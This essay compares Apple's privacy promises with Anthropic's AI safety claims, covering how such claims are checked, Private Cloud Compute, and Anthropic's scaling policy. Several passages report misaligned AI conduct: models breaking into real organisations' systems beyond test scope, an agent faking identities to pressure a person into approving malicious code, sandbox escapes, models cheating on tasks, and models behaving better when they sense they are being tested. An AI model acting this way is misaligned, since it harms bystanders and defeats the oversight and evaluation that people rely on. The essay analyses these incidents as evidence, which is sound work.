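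Amodei also wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", an unusual admission for someone who sells them. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agrees that they are unreliable but told the Associated Press that Amodei "caused this mess". She blames Anthropic more than any other company for "ridiculous hype" about what the technology can do.

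During the same week, Anthropic weakened a promise that bore much more directly on the hidden quality of its models. Kahn reports that it dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety controls. It promised instead to match or surpass its competitors' efforts, and to delay a model it considered a significant catastrophic risk only if it believed it had a clear lead. Claude's downloads doubled within days. Most of the new users had probably never heard of the policy, and could not easily have judged the change if they had. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, argues that "visible safety gets paid", and in this case customers rewarded a public confrontation but did not punish a change in the company's internal rules.

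### What did the Super Bowl commercials sell?

Earlier that month, Anthropic had run its first Super Bowl campaign, with a 60-second commercial before the game and a 30-second one during it (Axios, *AI, super drugs and smart glasses*, 2026). OpenAI had recently announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's line was "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude" (Lichtenberg, *why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman’s skin*, 2026). Anthropic also promised that advertisers would never influence Claude's answers and that Claude would not suggest other companies' products unasked (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s hilarious Super Bowl spot skewers potential AI ads*, 2026).

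In his 2014 letter, Tim Cook told customers to judge a company by how it makes money. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes almost the same argument. It says that when someone asks about running shoes or mortgage rates, "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer." A chatbot that earned money from a shoe company might recommend that company's shoes, and the user couldn't tell from the answer whether the money was the reason.

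Ben Thompson's term "strategy credit" fits this promise well, because Anthropic sells subscriptions and serves businesses and so had little advertising income to give up. OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers among its 900 million weekly users and needed some way to earn money from the rest. Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials "clearly dishonest" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*), and his protest gave them more publicity.

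The commercials were therefore much closer to Apple's privacy pitch than to a claim about safety. A chatbot without advertisements can still invent facts, help a hacker or deceive its user. The pledge to keep advertisements out of Claude is also easier to check than most claims about safety, since a single advertisement would break it. Users only have to take on trust the promise that advertisers don't influence the answers.

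### Would people pay more for safer AI?

An experiment in Zou's survey measured how much users value such promises. Each person made six choices between two imaginary AI plans that differed in price and in three practices, and could also choose neither. On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of the model's training data. Anthropic's campaign thus promised something users say they would pay for. Human review, the practice they most wanted to avoid, resembles the one that embarrassed Apple in 2019, when contractors listened to Siri recordings.

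These amounts come from hypothetical choices. More than 80% of the users were concerned about what happens to their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. The experiment also didn't test safety. The same method could estimate what users would pay for it, for example by including a plan from a company that lets outsiders audit its models. But people would first have to understand what an audit protects them from, which is harder to explain than the risk of a stranger reading their messages.

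*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) comes a little closer, finding that people who trust AI more are more willing to pay for AI agents, which carry out tasks for them. Each additional unit of trust was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay something every month. Among those who would pay, however, trust had no clear connection with how much. The study measured trust in AI in general, and people may trust AI because it has worked well for them rather than because they think it is safe. If trust in a particular company works the same way, a safety brand would bring in more customers without letting the company charge each of them more. As in the reputation models, the extra customers could still keep a company honest, provided that its ordinary price is above its costs.

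### What do businesses want?

Anthropic's most important customers are businesses, not consumers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on selling to businesses, and an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". The download figures don't show how those businesses reacted.

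Several experts thought Anthropic's dispute with the US government would help it with business customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s dispute with US government exposes deeper rifts over AI governance* (2026) quotes the consultant David Linthicum, who said many businesses want a supplier that will stick to its values "under pressure". These are predictions, not evidence of purchases, and most of the people SiliconANGLE approached declined to comment on such a political subject, so those who commented may not be typical.

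The research firm Gartner advised engineering leaders to treat "provider volatility as an immediate continuity risk" and to make sure they can change suppliers quickly. A business that has built its software around one model can't easily switch to another, because it has to retest everything that depends on the model. A supplier whose principles might provoke a government ban is a riskier choice for such a business, however much its managers admire those principles. For a company with military contracts, a ban might be reason enough to choose another supplier.

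### Safety or a better model?

Model quality explains Anthropic's growth better than its reputation for safety does. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. Anthropic has the same reputation whatever the task, so reputation can't easily explain the difference. Programmers may care more about safety than other people do, but a simpler explanation is that Claude writes good code, which they can check for themselves. Anthropic's finances also support this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its standards. He attributes the slowdown mainly to its models being weaker relative to competitors', although he also mentions data retention and the season. Damage to its reputation could also have contributed,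 because Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Kantrowitz expects AI companies to compete on brand as their models become equally capable. A buyer who sees no difference between two models might well choose the company she trusts more. A reputation for safety would then be a tie-breaker, helping Anthropic win customers only while its models are about as good as anyone else's.

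### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic seems to share this view. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company acknowledged in its October 2026 filing to go public that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It added that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to put safety measures in place.

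Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's stance on safety as both a credential and a business risk. The opening page describes Anthropic's legal form, which requires it to balance profit against a public benefit, as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. In the risk factors, Anthropic warns that its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It also warns that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan adds that Amodei's personal reputation is among the risks.

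A dispute that doubled Claude's downloads can thus also lose Anthropic sales. People who admired the refusal could show it by downloading a free app, while a defence contractor had to consider its own standing with the government. Risk factors are one-sided evidence, though, because companies list everything that might go wrong so that investors can't later claim they were misled, and have no such reason to list the customers won by a good reputation. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect a reputation for making such sacrifices to appeal to investors.

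Anthropic's reputation for safety may be worth more in recruitment. Axios asserts, without giving figures, that the company's valuation depends on its brand as the "safe" alternative. It also notes that the refusal won Anthropic goodwill among technical staff, whom every lab needs. Employees see much more of a company's conduct than customers do, so they would probably be the first to stop believing a safety brand that no longer matched the facts.

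Some outside specialists have already rejected the brand. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined a statement attacking the gap between Anthropic's "safety" branding and its race to build AI that improves itself. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a $1 trillion company losing allies in the movement that helped create it. The statement is too recent to have affected any published sales figures, and it could affect sales only if Anthropic's customers heard of it and believed it.

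## Can outsiders check a safety claim as they can check a privacy claim?

Buyers can't judge privacy or safety for themselves, but concern for its reputation can still keep a company honest if outsiders can catch and publicise a broken promise. Researchers can do this for many privacy claims, because an app that tracks people has to send data somewhere. Outsiders may miss an unsafe AI model, because it may do nothing wrong until it is used in a situation that nobody tested.

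### How researchers test an app

Researchers can read an app's code without running it and look for tracking libraries, ready-made software that sends data to advertising or analytics companies. This works for thousands of apps at a time, but finding a library doesn't prove that the app uses it. Researchers can also run the app and record what it sends over the internet. This shows data actually leaving the phone, but only what the app sends during the test.

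In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues used both methods to see what changed after App Tracking Transparency (ATT). They started from 12,000 apps they had collected earlier from the UK App Store. In October 2021 they re-downloaded the apps that developers had updated under Apple's new rules, which gave them old and new versions of 1,759 apps. They dropped 74 that failed in testing.

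Apps usually encrypt their traffic, so the researchers jailbroke two iPhones, exploiting a flaw in Apple's software to gain full control. They disabled the check an app uses to confirm that it is connected to the right server, which let them read the outgoing traffic. They ran each app for 30 seconds without touching it, and when testing the new versions they set the phone to refuse all tracking.

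| | Before ATT | After ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent out the advertising identifier (IDFA) | 26.0% | 0% |
| Apps with at least one tracking library | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Tracking libraries in the median app | 3 | 3 |
| Average number of tracking domains contacted at first start | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent out the iPhone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

None of the new app versions sent the IDFA, as Apple had promised, but little else improved. Most apps still sent details such as the phone's model, language and software version, which companies can use for fingerprinting, a practice Apple bans. The rise in tracking domains is weak evidence of more tracking, because Google had reorganised its services so that the same app contacted more of its addresses.

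The researchers caught one clear violation. Nine apps sent details to Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Umeng used them to calculate a shared identifier on its own servers and send it back to the apps. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, but some of the apps were still doing this in February 2022. Others had added another layer of encryption, so the researchers could no longer read their messages, which were about the same size as before.

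An outsider can see what data leaves a phone but not what a company, including Apple, does with it afterwards. Kollnig and colleagues saw the App Store send Apple the phone's serial number and an identifier linked to the customer's account. But no test of a phone could confirm Apple's statement that it aims advertisements only at groups of at least 5,000 people.

Apple also makes this research harder than necessary by encrypting even free apps, while Google encrypts only paid ones. Bypassing the encryption puts researchers in a legal grey area. Partly for this reason, no large study of privacy in iPhone apps appeared between 2013 and the same team's earlier work.

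### Are the privacy labels accurate?

Of the updated apps, 22.2% were labelled as collecting no data. Among these, 80.2% contained at least one tracking library, and 68.6% contacted a known tracking domain as soon as they opened. The share with false labels is probably lower than 80.2%, because some libraries may be inactive and the count includes SKAdNetwork, Apple's own tool for measuring advertisements. The contact with tracking domains is better evidence of false labels. Most of these roughly 370 apps were obscure, and only three were in the App Store charts.

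Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, made a much larger comparison, checking the labels of 474,669 apps against their privacy policies. They trained a language model to sort policy passages by what data the developer collects, why, and whether the data can identify the user, then translated the results into Apple's label categories. Among apps labelled as collecting no data, 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise. Only 4% of paid apps were labelled as linking data to users' identities, but the policies suggested that 76% did.

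A contradiction between a label and a policy doesn't show which is wrong. Developers often copy policies from templates, which may allow for collecting data that the app never collects. The language model also makes mistakes. Ali and colleagues cite a smaller study by Xiao and colleagues that gives more direct evidence, because it compared labels with the data that apps actually sent. It found that 67% of 5,102 apps had labels that didn't accurately disclose their data practices.

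Apple does not verify the labels, although people tend to assume that somebody has. Since downloads fell most for apps whose labels disclosed tracking, a developer who falsely claims to collect nothing can take customers from an honest one. Apple could catch many of these false claims by checking the code automatically, as Kollnig and colleagues suggest. A claim that is easy to check can still be false for years if nobody with the power to correct it checks it.

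### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple's most ambitious attempt to make a privacy promise verifiable concerns its AI features. A large AI model needs more computing power than a phone has, so the phone must send some requests to a server. End-to-end encryption can't protect them there, because the model has to read a request to answer it. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which is meant to prevent anyone else, including Apple's own staff, from reading the request or keeping it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how it works:

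1. If the phone can't handle a request itself, it packages the user's prompt with the choice of model and some settings.
2. The phone asks for available servers without giving any personal information. A relay run by another company hides its internet address, so an attacker can't steer a particular person's requests to a compromised machine.
3. Each server offers a signed "measurement" of its software, a code that changes if anyone alters the software. The phone looks for the measurement in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can open it.
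4. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no general-purpose logging and no remote access through which staff could watch a request.
5. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, and researchers can examine it and run it on a Mac.

Suppose Apple wanted to store people's requests secretly. If it left the altered software out of the log, phones wouldn't send that software any requests. If Apple added the software to the log, it would have to publish the software, and researchers could find the change. Apple also can't remove a log entry without being detected.

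Researchers still have to take parts of the system on trust. They may have to wait 90 days to see new software, and they get most of it in compiled form, which is harder to read than source code. They also depend on the server's chips to report accurately what software is running. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider.

The security firm Trail of Bits judged Apple's design to be far better than many others. But Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warns that Apple can keep its promise to delete data only if it doesn't train models on the requests, because a model retains traces of its training data. Apple describes PCC as a system for answering requests, so the warning isn't evidence that Apple has broken its promise.

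### What changed when Siri began to use Gemini

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Their joint statement (Google, 2026) said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and PCC, which at that time ran on Apple's own servers. In March, MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026) reported that those servers' chips, designed for consumer devices, were poorly suited to models as large as Gemini.

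Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres in June, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. Siri now handles simple requests on the phone and sends harder ones to Apple's servers and the most demanding to a custom Gemini-based model on Google Cloud. The Next Web puts that model at 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Basing Siri on Gemini doesn't in itself give Google any data, since Apple can run the model on machines Google doesn't control. The change of location matters more for privacy, because whoever runs a data centre has physical access to the servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices trust only software Apple has approved. Researchers can still inspect the software. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all Google hardware in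 the system. Where a compromised component could leak data, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software.

Users now have to trust chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google as well as Apple's design. Requiring two suppliers to agree may protect them better against one dishonest company, but it also complicates the system. Apple also said the protections would be "gradually ramping" up during a summer preview, so early users had to take more on trust than the slogan "Private Cloud Compute" implied.

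### What AI companies let outsiders see

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers hacking, automated AI research, help with biological and chemical weapons, and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals people intended. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has stricter safeguards.

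In the card, Anthropic reports that it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. But Anthropic wrote the card about its own product, much as app developers fill in their own privacy labels.

Outside testers provide a more independent check, but their access is limited. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment also covered only how well the model could do AI research, a small part of safety.

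METR assessed Mythos 5.2 under a similar agreement. The observations METR (2026) published with the model's release in November dated from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier. METR has since completed a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, using much more internal information, so a company can give outsiders deeper access when it chooses.

Outside tests can find serious problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The testers had a record of what the model did, so this finding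 is as solid as one based on a captured IDFA (Apple's advertising identifier).

Even a company with full access can overlook such evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 test records before it disclosed three break-ins in July. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. Those records revealed a fourth break-in, from January, which no customer could have discovered and which Anthropic itself took about seven months to find. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

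### Why passing the tests isn't enough

A failed test proves more than a passed one. Suppose a model completes 1,000 typical tasks without misbehaving. It could still misbehave in 0.3% of such tasks, since a model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, it would misbehave 3,000 times a day if customers gave it a million tasks daily. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but testers can't include situations they haven't thought of.

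A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, less often than earlier versions. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

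A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, so Anthropic also uses tools that partly interpret the model's internal activity. These tools linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of one set of test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good test result.

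One experiment suggests that the discount could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and the paper describes its results as very tentative. Because the prompt announced the test, the experiment doesn't show how often the model would detect one unaided.

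Testers encountered this problem before Mythos 5.2. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

Apps can also behave differently under test, and Kollnig and colleagues warn that some may have done so on their jailbroken phones. But a developer who wants an app to hide its tracking has to write code to do it, and a researcher can look for that code. A model can learn in training to behave better when watched, without anyone instructing it to, and that tendency is spread across billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

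An AI company could borrow Apple's method to prove that customers are using the same model that outsiders tested. This would be valuable, especially when the tests happen weeks before release, but it would not predict how the model will behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release, monitoring and incident handling. Monitoring can reveal what tests missed, but only once the model is in use, and the company usually sees the results first.

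Some safety claims are easier to check. Anyone can try to talk a public model into helping with a cyberattack, and a single success disproves a claim that it always refuses. A model's errors in everyday work are also easy to find. Outsiders have the most difficulty checking claims about what a model will do when it acts alone and the stakes are high.

### A promise that Anthropic could withdraw

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) limits what Apple can do with a Siri request even if its managers change their minds. But many safety promises concern a company's future decisions, which software can't enforce. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023.

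Anthropic's policy required it to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. On its face, this commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the commitment with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do.

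Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

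Anthropic also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world "less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The uncertainty about thresholds is a real difficulty, because if Anthropic's own staff can't tell whether a model has crossed one, outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken a promise to stop there. The argument about competitors is plausible too, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Customers could learn something about the company from a promise to pause precisely because keeping it would be expensive while others carried on.

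Version 3.0 added some ways to check on Anthropic. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. This could become a better check than the old pledge because the reviewers would see internal evidence. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it said in February that its current models did not yet require a review. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8. Revisions don't necessarily weaken the policy, but they make it harder for customers to know which promise they are relying on.

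Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, to show that it was "open for business". She had long thought that Anthropic focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do. She may be right about the company's motives, but its stated reasons could also be true.

The November 2026 statement that the Center for AI Safety joined mainly criticizes Anthropic's strategy of racing to build AI that improves itself. Anyone can compare that strategy with the company's earlier promises, but the comparison shows little about how Claude behaves.

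Anthropic openly announced its February policy change, and Apple openly announced that it was withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in the UK, so neither company deceived its customers about these changes. But a promise to pause is meant for an emergency, so it is worth much less than it seems if the company can withdraw it before one comes, even if the company never breaks it.

### How much of Apple's promise is policy?

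Much of Apple's privacy promise also depends on company policy, including how it handles iCloud data that ADP doesn't cover, its promise about Siri recordings and the minimum of 5,000 people for targeted advertisements. The ban on fingerprinting depends on Apple's enforcement, which was slow in the case of Umeng's identifier.

Apple can stop offering even its technical protections, as it did with ADP in Britain. But it can't read the data that ADP protects just by changing a policy. It has to get the customer to turn ADP off, which she will notice. An AI company could shorten its safety tests or ignore a worrying result without asking its customers to do anything.

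## Who is protected, and who bears the cost?

An iPhone owner who turns off Advanced Data Protection exposes her own photos and backups, but if an AI company shortens its safety tests, many of the people it puts at risk have never used its models. Customers therefore have a selfish reason to pay for privacy but no such reason to pay for much of AI safety, even if they could check every claim.

### When will a buyer pay for safety?

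Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $10 a year per customer. It prevents $4 of expected harm to the customer (a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $4,000, say) and $40 of expected harm to other people. The measure is worth having because it prevents $44 of harm for $10. But a self-interested customer who pays the $10 gets only $4 of protection, so she would do better with a competitor that leaves the measure out and charges $10 less.

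Now suppose the same measure prevents $12 of harm to the customer and $32 to others.

| Per customer per year | $4 to the customer, $40 to others | $12 to the customer, $32 to others |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | $10 | $10 |
| Total harm prevented | $44 | $44 |
| Gain to everyone together | $34 | $34 |
| Gain to a customer who pays the full cost | −$6 | $2 |

With the second split, the customer will pay for the measure, and strangers get $32 of protection free. The measure is worth the same to society under either split, but the market supplies it only when the customer's share of the benefit exceeds the cost.

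Even the second split assumes that the customer can tell whether she is getting what she pays for. If she can't, the seller needs a premium on top of the $10 to stay honest, according to Shapiro's formula. At 10% interest, the premium is $1 if buyers discover cheating after one year and $2.10 if they need two. The customer has only $2 to spare, so a two-year delay would stop the sale. With the first split, testing and disclosure don't help, because even a perfectly informed customer gets only $4 for her $10.

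Customers aren't entirely selfish. With the first split, someone who counts a dollar of harm to a stranger as 15 cents of harm to herself would be barely willing to pay, since 15% of $40 makes up the missing $6. Some of the people who downloaded Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon presumably did so out of concern for others. A company buying software for thousands of employees may find it harder to justify the extra expense to its shareholders.

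Liability law could also close the gap. If injured strangers could recover their full losses from the AI company, the company would save $40 by spending $10, whatever its customers wanted. This works less well for a catastrophe, because the losses could far exceed what the company could pay.

### Who was harmed in the 2026 break-ins?

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The first was OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

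Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's first disclosure and found three incidents. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one Claude model got into a working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

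Meta reported in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used login details found in a public repository. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, and it took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

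The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests that went wrong at Meta and Google, and it linked both incidents to the fault Anthropic had disclosed. The models had unintended internet access. In the separate British tests, one agent created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

The victims were harmed as bystanders. Some may also have subscribed to Claude or ChatGPT, but their subscriptions had nothing to do with the harm, and cancelling would not have protected them. Ordinary subscribers noticed no change in the product. In Anthropic's case, the search began after a competitor's disclosure, not a customer complaint.

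These incidents are better evidence of who unsafe AI harms than of how much it harms them. The known damage was small, and the testers had turned off safeguards that customers' models normally have. But a model that could do the same with its safeguards on would endanger many more people of the same kind.

### Privacy protects other people too

The contrast between privacy and AI safety is only partial, because privacy also affects people other than the customer. An app that copies a user's contacts collects the names and numbers of friends who never agreed to it. Encryption protects both the sender and the recipient of a message, and the Siri contractors overheard people who may not have owned an Apple device. The study that linked App Tracking Transparency (ATT) to fewer fraud complaints compared whole districts, so some of the benefit may have gone to people without iPhones.

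Privacy can also harm outsiders. The same encryption that protects honest owners protected Syed Rizwan Farook's phone from the FBI, and some of his victims sided with the government. The shops that lost sales after ATT weren't Apple's customers in that transaction either. Still, the phone's owner gets much of the benefit, so most privacy features resemble the second split in the example.

Some AI safety work also protects the customer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A business that lets Claude work in its database has good reason to fear both. Training that removes these tendencies protects both the customer and strangers, and the customer may well pay for it.

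Other measures, such as a model's refusal to help design a biological weapon, benefit the honest customer very little, and the filter behind that refusal may occasionally block her legitimate work.

A safety measure can take privacy away from the buyer. When Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, it announced it would keep records of all use for 30 days to prevent jailbreaks, including use by businesses it had promised by contract to keep nothing from. Customers gave up some confidentiality to make other people's attacks easier to stop, so in the terms of the example, the measure's benefit to the typical customer was negative even before counting the price.

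Anthropic has since reduced this burden. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining the customer's data. Better engineering could therefore resolve part of the conflict between safety and privacy, but customers first had to accept cruder safeguards or use another model.

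### Was privacy cheap for Apple?

A company's willingness to bear a cost is evidence of how seriously it takes its promise. One of Ben Thompson's terms for such a cost is "strategy tax", meaning "anything that makes a product less likely to succeed" but that the company includes to serve a larger aim. His example in 2013 was Microsoft, which had just released Office for the iPhone but not the iPad. Office would do best if it ran on everything, but keeping it off the iPad helped Microsoft sell Windows.

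The opposite is a strategy credit, a decision that makes a company look good and requires little sacrifice. In Stratechery's *Strategy Credit*, Thompson applied the term to Apple's statement that it chose not to keep certain customer data. Apple had no business use for that data, so he saw nothing to praise or condemn. He added that Apple did keep its customers' credit card details, which it needed.

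Blockworks' *Strategy credits where they're due* compares strategy taxes to a peacock's tail, which is a convincing sign of fitness because a weak bird couldn't sustain one. By the same logic, a company that gives up something valuable for its principles is more believable than one whose principles require no sacrifice. Thompson is "far more impressed" when a company's values conflict with its business model.

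However, a promise that costs a seller little to keep is safer for customers, because the seller has little reason to break it. Customers should worry when their data becomes valuable to Apple, because keeping the promise then starts to cost the company money.

Peters (2019), in *Ben Thompson*, quotes Thompson as writing that Apple had made privacy a priority and was "now paying strategy taxes" on its use of data. His main examples were Siri and Maps, where he judged Google to be far ahead. He also wondered whether Apple had neglected podcasts because making money from them depended on collecting data about listeners.

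Apple denied that there was a trade-off, writing on a privacy page reproduced in Peters's *How Apple weaponized privacy* that great experiences "don't have to come at the expense of your privacy". If that is true, Apple gave up little to protect privacy, and its record is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice. Thompson's evidence that Apple did give something up was the quality of its products, but quality alone can't show whether the cause was a shortage of data, weaker engineering or slower management.

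Apple's later decision to base Siri on Google's Gemini shows that Apple was behind in AI, but not that privacy was the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI built leading models without owning a phone platform, so a company evidently doesn't need years of phone owners' data to build one.

A shortage of data may matter more for improving a model after release. In Stratechery's 2026 essay on Anthropic, Thompson argues that records of real use are the most powerful way to improve models. He thinks this partly explains why AI companies subsidise their subscriptions so heavily, and cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude. The companies are also competing for users, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the data. But Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes each request after answering it, so Apple gives up data that its competitors seem willing to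 pay for.

Apple also gave up whatever it could have earned from advertising based on detailed profiles of its customers. Nobody can say how much that was, and customers who had bought expensive phones might have objected to such ads.

Privacy therefore made Apple look good at little cost when the company first advertised it, but has probably become moderately costly since. Apple has been less willing to protect privacy when the cost was large and easy to calculate, as with Google's payments and iCloud in China.

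### What does the training delay cost Anthropic?

Anthropic's largest recent sacrifice for safety was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive disclosed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

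Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Each week of the release pause may cost more than a week's delay in training, because Anthropic has already paid to build any model it holds back.

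Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that he announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when new shareholders were presumably hoping for growth.

Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If it released a new model six weeks late, it would keep most of that revenue because its current models would remain on sale. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, the delay would cost roughly $770 million. The tenth is only an assumption, and Anthropic might make up some of the time later.

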